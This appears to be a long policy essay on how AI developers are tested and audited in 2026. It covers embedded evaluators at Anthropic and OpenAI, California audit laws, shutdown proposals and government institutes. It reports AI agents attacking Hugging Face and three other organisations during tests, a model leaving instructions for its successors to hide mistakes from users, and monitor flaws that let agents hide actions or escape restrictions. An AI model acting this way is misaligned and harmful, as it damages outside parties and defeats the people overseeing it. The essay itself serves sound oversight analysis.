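The choice of test also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the attack came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they kept working. Anyone who sets an impossible task for a capable model with reduced safeguards therefore creates a hazard as well as measuring one.

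OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. The company went through more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three other organisations (Fortune, 2026). Freedman and Hadfield write that a contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody detected the breaches when they happened.

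Having outsiders test an AI model can add to the danger, because each new evaluator is another place where containment can fail. Deeper access makes evaluations more reliable, but it often includes versions of the model without its usual safeguards. Tests can also be dangerous in nuclear power. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test in April 1986. American reactor owners must check whether an unusual test needs the regulator's permission before they run it. A similar rule for AI would have to cover both developers and outside evaluators.

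The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was only partly independent. OpenAI asked two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI limited the period they examined. Fortune (2026) gives this period as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives it as 26 June to 13 July. Both ranges exclude the warning signs of late May. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they marked.

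METR has since called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers conduct these investigations, or at least review the company's own. American air accident investigators already have more freedom than METR proposes, since the NTSB decides for itself how far back to look.

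## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the attack on Hugging Face. In September 2026, a few weeks after the two groups published their findings, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" to give outsiders a more lasting place inside his company. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

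Both promises concerned embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside an AI company with what Altman called "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". By late November, the companies had turned these phrases into quite different contracts.

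### Why evaluators want to see the training

By 2026, outsiders had been testing unreleased models for years. OpenAI has given them early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it arranged outside tests of several GPT-5 abilities, including deception and cyberattacks. An article listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* calls for third parties to also assess training runs, the long computations that produce models.

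Testing a finished model can miss problems that show up in its training records. Suppose a company trains a model to write software and rewards it whenever it reports that a program works, even when the report is false. This teaches the model to lie about its work. An evaluator who questions the finished model may still get only honest answers, especially if the model recognises the test, but someone with the training records can count how often a false report earned a reward.

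Evaluating a model earlier also leaves more time to act, because once it is finished, the developer has paid for the training and probably set a launch date. A check before release would also have missed the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports another case, in which OpenAI found during training that GPT-5.6 Sol was leaving instructions for later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users.

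Letting evaluators watch the training has drawbacks too. They inevitably see methods that competitors would like to copy. If they also suggest changes to the training and later judge the result, they are partly reviewing their own work, as auditors did when they sold advice to the companies they audited.

### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic withholds customers' data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture.

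Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The company therefore lets a few outsiders see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It thinks they need expertise, including the ability to notice when a model is only pretending to behave well. It also thinks they need financial and operational independence, enough access to see how the company trained and safeguarded its models, and freedom to publish.

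Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the material. Anthropic could still hide an embarrassing fact by calling it a trade secret, but METR could publicly dispute that claim.

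METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly | No evaluator named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

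SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. A trial period is understandable when an evaluator will see dangerous information, but it also means that a new evaluator writes its first report knowing that Anthropic will then decide whether to give it more access and freedom.

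METR's own record is somewhat reassuring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey about how much its models speed up research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and thought Anthropic had overlooked a way research could speed up substantially. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator, so the criticism had evidently not ended the relationship.

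Excluding model architecture may matter more than it seems. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read it to catch bad intentions. Some proposed designs would let a model reason for longer while writing down less. An evaluator who can't see the architecture may struggle to judge how far to trust the written reasoning, although tests of the model would still give some evidence.

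### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic had named its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, a month earlier, on 18 September. Accenture is a consulting company with about 799,000 employees, and its AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will try to provoke bad behaviour in models, test safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, but this figure doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture.

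Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic would prefer long-term funding to come from a pool or government, and plans to try several arrangements until such a system exists. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that METR and other non-profits were discussing pilots they would fund themselves. Pooled or government funding would weaken the financial tie between evaluator and client, which distorted pollution audits in Gujarat.

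Accenture has commercial ties to Anthropic beyond the evaluation fee. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its model, Claude (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A report that damaged Claude's reputation could therefore hurt a business Accenture is trying to build.

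Accenture is big enough to survive that. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, and $1 billion spread over five years is about 0.3 per cent of that annual figure. But Arthur Andersen was also large compared with Enron, and the partners who ran the Enron account still depended on it. Readers of a Faculty report would want to know whether the pay and promotion of Faculty's staff depend on Accenture's sales of Claude. The agreement allows Accenture to evaluate other developers and Anthropic to hire other evaluators, so neither relies wholly on the other for this work.

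### The argument over what evaluators may publish

Despite the September promises of editorial freedom, both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work. Another would have stopped an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

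A ban on evaluators working with more than one developer would protect secrets, but it would make already scarce specialists harder to find. An evaluator confined to one developer also depends more on that developer's goodwill and can't compare its practices with those of others.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports and only removed confidential information. It said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

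Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. METR and Redwood, for example, said that concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their Hugging Face report. This concern affected their wording without anyone having to threaten them. They had asked OpenAI about gaps in its data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit.

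### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in a post called "Our first phase of embedded assessments". The agreements cover models during training and internal use, the period Apollo Research wanted outsiders to examine. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, presented them partly as a way to meet its commitments under a voluntary White House accord on AI.

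| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms that are known |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
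| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training | Uses models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. It will assess four claims, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). "Subversion" here means a model secretly working against its developer's intentions.

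1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate provocation do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, someone could detect that reasoning.

The fourth claim supports the others, because seeing no attempts at subversion is reassuring only if OpenAI would have noticed one. Apollo will have access to selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and the computing power to run its own tests. OpenAI can withhold material for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

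OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusion. The rule for what employees tell Apollo is stricter. If an engineer says that her team ignored an alarm about a model, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds separate proof, such as a log of the alarm. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

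The rule stops Apollo from publishing office rumors as fact. But some of the most useful things employees know, such as why a manager chose to go ahead, may not be logged. In those cases, OpenAI decides whether the public hears about them, although a published refusal would suggest that there was something to disclose.

Apollo's access to staff is also limited. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance, and the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. She thinks employees help outsiders find out what they are missing. An engineer would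 probably be reluctant to share awkward information if OpenAI had to be told about the conversation first.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

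Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI conceded part of the argument when it described METR's assignment in a footnote as less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have.

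Mowshowitz's overall assessment is fairer. He welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but he says they do not fulfill Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. Such work can still make models safer, but OpenAI should not count it as an independent check.

### The two companies compared

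| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | METR itself, under the plan discussed in September | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, with three exclusions | More limited than METR's so far | Chosen models, records and staff, different for each assessor |
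| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticise | More limited than METR's so far | Redaction of confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced | None announced |

The companies differ most in the access they give evaluators to employees. At Anthropic, any employee may raise an issue with METR's team, so the team can in principle learn something neither side expected. At OpenAI, the assessors mostly investigate questions set in advance. But a small team may finish such a narrow assignment properly, and readers can tell exactly what it covered.

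On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a standard for judging such agreements. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people who work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which benefit if companies accept the conditions. The signatories ask for at least the following.

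1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. The company does not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings.
2. Companies admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions protect only a few listed interests, such as security and privacy, and the company has limited time to make them.
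4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, and the evaluators' funding is secure even if they make such findings.
5. Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including candid private conversations with staff. Only the sensitive data of customers and other outsiders may be off limits.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the letter's conditions. It largely meets those on publishing, but its exclusion of model architecture and legally privileged information goes beyond what the letter allows. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business because it sells services built on Claude. Anthropic's first tier fails the condition on editorial control because SecureBio needs permission to publish.

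OpenAI does well on variety, with four organisations that study different risks. It limits their access to lists of approved staff and materials, which falls well short of what the letter describes. OpenAI's right to remove the evidence behind a finding could be compatible with the letter if the company used it only to protect the listed interests. Jacob Steinhardt, who heads Transluce, signed the letter, and two months later Transluce accepted narrower terms. An evaluator offered such terms can refuse them and learn nothing, or accept them and hope to negotiate better ones next time.

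Neither company appears to have guaranteed that evaluators will keep their access after a damaging report. An evaluator that covers its own costs, as METR planned to do at Anthropic, could still lose access even though it has no fee to lose.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Forum's letter would protect evaluators from retaliation but barely covers employees who talk to them. This gap became important around the start of October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

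Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. They suspect OpenAI wanted to punish them for speaking out about safety, and they feared it would use the dismissals as a reason to withdraw from METR.

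OpenAI gives a different account in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described publicly. It denies that their safety concerns played any part in the decision to fire them. In the same 9 October statement, OpenAI promised agreements with outside assessors within weeks, and it announced one with METR in November.

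The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected a leak about the internal design of its models. According to Balesni, its investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood and had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, denies leaking confidential information to the press. Security staff looked at the researchers' phones and found that some researchers had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal for this use, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice.

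Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified. Companies have to be able to protect secrets, and a researcher with good intentions may still have broken a rule. But the dismissals affect other employees regardless of who was right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would help honest employees whichever account is true.

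### What evaluators have found so far

The first findings from something like embedded evaluation came from a pilot before the September promises. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. An escort accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

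Two outside evaluators found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's AI monitoring system, as Reuters reported on 22 October in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. Another might have let agents from OpenAI's programming tool Codex get around their restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions. The evaluators found these serious faults in about three weeks, while OpenAI was still expanding the system.

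OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed that OpenAI could redact the summary, and they could not disclose the redactions independently. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this.

The same thing had happened in April with the British government's AI Security Institute. Its experts took six hours to get around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and released the model, although the institute could not properly test the final version. In both cases the evaluator did its job, but the public had only the developer's word that the repair worked. A contract could fix this fairly cheaply by giving evaluators the right to repeat a failed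 test.

Boise State Public Radio also mentions a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development, which has led some researchers to worry about AI systems building their successors. Apollo's reports will take longer, since its four months would run until mid-March 2027 even if they had started on the day of the announcement.

Google, Meta and xAI appear to have announced no comparable arrangements by late November 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which Google and Meta took part, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, so that it could study the risks from agents used inside the companies. xAI did not take part. The Forum's letter cites, as support for embedding evaluators, posts by executives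 including Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory. Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House accord.

### How close this is to bank supervision

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticize the arrangement. He argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI laboratory because they will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He considers the arrangement a real step forward but wants the team to grow as the models become more capable.

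METR would struggle to send many more people, because six were already between an eighth and more than a quarter of its staff. It can also use AI to read documents, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation, but METR and Redwood acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. AI models used to check an AI company may also have the same faults they are used to find.

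American bank examiners differ from METR more in legal power than in numbers. They can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them is a crime. Their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers. The bank pays fees to the agency but can't choose its examiners or make them leave. Senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have examined. Anthropic, by contrast, admitted METR voluntarily, decides what counts as model architecture, and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement.

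Unlike bank examiners, METR can publish its conclusions. Examiners' reports are normally confidential, partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank. In this respect METR is more like American air accident investigators, though the investigators can legally demand evidence and METR can only ask for it.

Examiners with full legal powers can still miss problems or fail to get them corrected quickly. JPMorgan Chase's main regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left the responsible unit's figures out of its regular reports and that the examiners had not noticed. Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had noticed serious weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not made the bank correct them quickly enough.

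## Laws and proposals that assign the roles in AI

METR's team can stay inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agrees. A law could give evaluators a more secure position by specifying who may do the work, what they may see and what happens after an unfavorable report. On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires any company to have an audit. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, California is the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits.

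### Who may audit AI in California

The first law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. *AB 1405* (2026), published online by the Californian news organisation CalMatters, has the final wording. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For example, an auditor could check whether a large developer runs the tests it promised in its safety framework, which a 2025 law, SB 53, requires it to publish and follow.

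Much of the work of evaluators such as METR may fall outside this definition. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon is not obviously a check on the company's controls. An earlier draft of the second law, SB 813, would have covered audits of whether a model itself met the state's minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. The legislature settled on audits of procedures instead, which are easier to carry out but provide less information about the model.

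AB 1405 bars an auditor from auditing its own work, or from auditing a company if the auditor has an interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. A reasonable fee does not count as such an interest. The auditor also may not assign to the audit anyone who had a major part in the audited work as the company's employee in the previous 12 months. Accenture sells services built on Claude, which might disqualify it from a covered audit of Anthropic, depending on how the state interprets "reasonably".

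The rule on leaving for a job with the audited company is weaker. An earlier version of the bill made auditors wait 12 months after an audit. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so they can join the company as soon as their work on it ends. The law treats licensed accountants, as Arthur Andersen's partners were, as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

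AB 1405 requires the auditor to report what it found, how the company could fix any faults, and what it could not see. The last item is useful because it puts a developer's refusal to give access in writing. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company. The state can investigate misconduct, and can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem. The law protects an auditor's employees who report their employer's violations, but it does not protect a developer's employees who talk to the auditor, which was the difficulty at OpenAI.

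SB 813 adds a voluntary higher status, the independent verification organisation (IVO). According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must show expertise in assessing AI risks and propose its own benchmarks and methods. The state's Government Operations Agency decides whether these are good enough. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the payment may not depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding change that affects its independence.

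Banning payment by result prevents only the most direct way of buying a favorable report. The auditors in Gujarat had a reason to write clean reports even without a bonus, because plants could hire someone else the next time. The agency can suspend an IVO for a conflict of interest or poor work, but it will have trouble detecting leniency unless someone repeats some of the tests, and SB 813 does not provide for that.

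The agency also has to set up working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, among others, to help identify standards. The engineers are needed because few other people know how the models work, but including them means that companies will help choose the standards they are checked against. The Government Operations Agency also has a small conflict of interest, because it contains the department that keeps the inventory of the state's high-risk automated systems. It therefore oversees both AI auditors and part of the state's own use of AI. *SB 813*, a California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes a new state commission that would have had the agency's role.

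Summaries of the two laws differ on when the laws apply, partly because California Governor Newsom soon changed some of the dates. He signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September.

| Step | Date in the statute | Date after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Agency opens the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
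| Unregistered auditors may no longer do covered audits | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

Mondaq gives two different dates for the register, May 2027 and December 2027. The date in the order is December. A governor can tell an agency to work faster, but the order does not change the date when unregistered auditing becomes illegal.

### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists keep their records, and its author replaced the whole text in March. A Senate committee shelved it on 23 May, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records, so it was reasonable that summer to call it a failed bill, as some essays still do. The Senate revived it in January 2026, and the Assembly passed it on 30 August by 67 votes to 6. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that Andrew Freedman co-founded, as the source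 of the bill. Freedman is one of the two writers quoted earlier on AI companies grading their own homework.

The biggest change to the bill was in how far an audit would protect a developer from a lawsuit. Suppose a criminal uses a model to empty a pensioner's bank account, and she sues the developer. Under the March 2025 version, a private body approved by the attorney general could certify the model, and the certificate would have been an affirmative defence, which could defeat her claim. A later version created a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless she proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

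The weaker effect gives companies less reason to buy an audit, but also less reason to look for an easy one. Suppose a developer expects to pay $40 million in claims. A certificate that defeats them all is worth up to $40 million, however careless the certifier was. If a court instead looks at how thorough the audit was, a thorough audit that cuts expected claims by 5 per cent is worth $2 million, while a superficial one might be worth nothing. The $2 million is still several times the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate their most basic level of audit would cost.

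An audit can also hurt the company that paid for it. If the developer ignored the auditor's finding that its fraud filter did not work, the pensioner's lawyers could use the report against it. Mondaq tells clients that an audit may offer some protection but that the exact meaning of the phrase is unclear. Cautious lawyers may therefore advise companies with known weaknesses, which most need an audit, to avoid a covered one.

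### California's recommendations of November 2026

Newsom's order also asked for recommendations on tougher laws by 16 November. The Government Operations Agency met the deadline with a report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", which Newsom presented in Washington two days later. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which reprints his summary, says that the state rather than the companies should set baseline standards, and that companies should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

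This would make a voluntary scheme compulsory. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning evaluators to companies, as Gujarat's pollution board did after the experiment there. The month before, Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to keep working with them. Assignment would relieve much of that pressure, but it would be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, which had far more auditors to choose from.

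UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu, adds that IVOs would give the state their unredacted findings. That would close the most obvious gap in AB 1405, because a developer could keep its secrets from competitors without keeping them from the regulator.

A proposal to help fund CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors is less convincing. The surcharge would make audits more expensive, so while they remain voluntary it would discourage audits, which the state wants to encourage. This matters less if audits become compulsory. A surcharge on developers' spending on computing would raise money without discouraging audits.

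The proposal that attracted the most attention would let state officials order a model shut down immediately. According to UA.News, the process would run roughly as follows.

1. Officials have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model.
2. They choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, which may be less than a full shutdown.
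3. The order takes effect at once. The developer can challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it.
4. Officials lift the order when the danger has passed.
5. The state's Office of Emergency Services investigates and updates its safety guidance.

Developers would also have to show in advance that they can shut a model down. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar requirement, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

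The limits in the second and third steps are important because a mistaken order could do real damage if hospitals or banks had come to depend on the model. A harder problem is that an order can shut down only the copies on computers the developer controls. If a company has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, nobody can recall the copies. The power would suit models that run on the company's own servers, as most of the leading American ones do. Officials also have to be willing to use the power. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash, but left it flying. If the Office of Emergency Services also gave the shutdown order, it would be investigating its own decision, so the state would do better to give the two jobs to different bodies.

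The recommendations' support for licensing is unsurprising, because Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside experts behind them, has argued for licensed private verifiers for years. But the idea of having the state assign evaluators departs from her earlier proposal, in which companies choose them. The recommendations are not law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

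### Other states, Congress and the White House

Illinois has chosen to require audits, while Connecticut has chosen a pilot scheme for IVOs. A requirement guarantees that evaluators will have customers, including companies that would rather not be audited. But as in Gujarat, companies that have to buy an audit may look for the most lenient auditor. A pilot lets a state find such problems while the scheme is small. If only willing companies take part, though, they will probably be the more careful ones, and the results will look better than those of a compulsory scheme.

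In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would sort companies into tiers by size, put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing and require a yearly review of the market for evaluators. Tiers based on size spare a small company an audit that could cost more than its model. But they work badly if a small company can do great harm, for example by removing the safeguards from a large company's published model, so adding a tier based on what a model can do would help.

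The yearly review is the most original part, because a regulator normally learns that its evaluators have become too lenient only after a disaster. A good review could track how often each evaluator reports a serious fault, how much of its income comes from its largest client, and whether companies leave it after a bad report. Bond rating agencies would have looked worrying on the last two measures well before 2007. The results need careful interpretation, since an evaluator that reports few faults may simply have careful clients.

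The choice of the Commerce Department is more doubtful. Its main job is to help American business grow and export, so it would have a reason to license evaluators that companies find easy to work with. But the department already employs most of the federal government's civilian AI testers, and a new agency would take years to hire its own.

Another proposal would have the government review models. This would remove the client-pays problem, since developers could not reward a lenient reviewer with more work. But it would also concentrate errors and political pressure in one place, and the NRC's experience suggests that reviewers would either take a long time or be ordered to work faster. The two proposals could be combined, with private evaluators running the tests and officials deciding how to act on the results, provided that the officials can recognise a bad test.

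Neither approach had become federal law by mid-November, when Newsom complained about the lack of national rules. A bill that has not passed both chambers lapses when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

The federal government has instead relied on a promise that nobody can enforce in court. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an accord on superintelligence, which Trump described as "morally binding". According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

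A voluntary promise can still change behaviour. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four assessors in November, and a company that publicly promises an auditor will be embarrassed to have none. The promise is least useful in the most important case, when an auditor objects to a model that the company badly wants to release, because the company may lose a great deal of money by heeding the objection and only some goodwill by ignoring it.

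### Public evaluators inside departments that promote AI

Several governments, including those of Britain and the United States, have set up their own AI evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also works to attract data centres and get more British businesses to use AI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Taxpayers fund both, so neither depends on fees from developers. But both generally need developers' agreement to get early access to models, and neither can forbid a release.

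Neither institute has a dual mandate in the strict sense, because neither regulates anything. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which could refuse a permit but had a reason not to, they have no permits to refuse. They are more like a laboratory in a ministry that wants the product to succeed. The laboratory may measure honestly, but the ministry decides its budget, what it studies and possibly what it publishes.

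When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its current name in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", he told it to test models for national security risks and to help protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. The same small staff therefore tests American models and argues on behalf of the firms that make them. That September, CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Lutnick presented it as proof of American dominance. The measurements may well have been right, but he seems unlikely to give the same publicity to a finding that embarrassed an American developer.

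The British institute has no comparable duty to speak for industry. However, ministers created it without a statute, so they can change its work without asking Parliament, as they did in February 2025 when they renamed it and narrowed its focus to security. Its record gives some grounds for trust, since its success in getting around GPT-5.5's safeguards became public. But the institute lacked the power to make OpenAI wait while it tested the repair.

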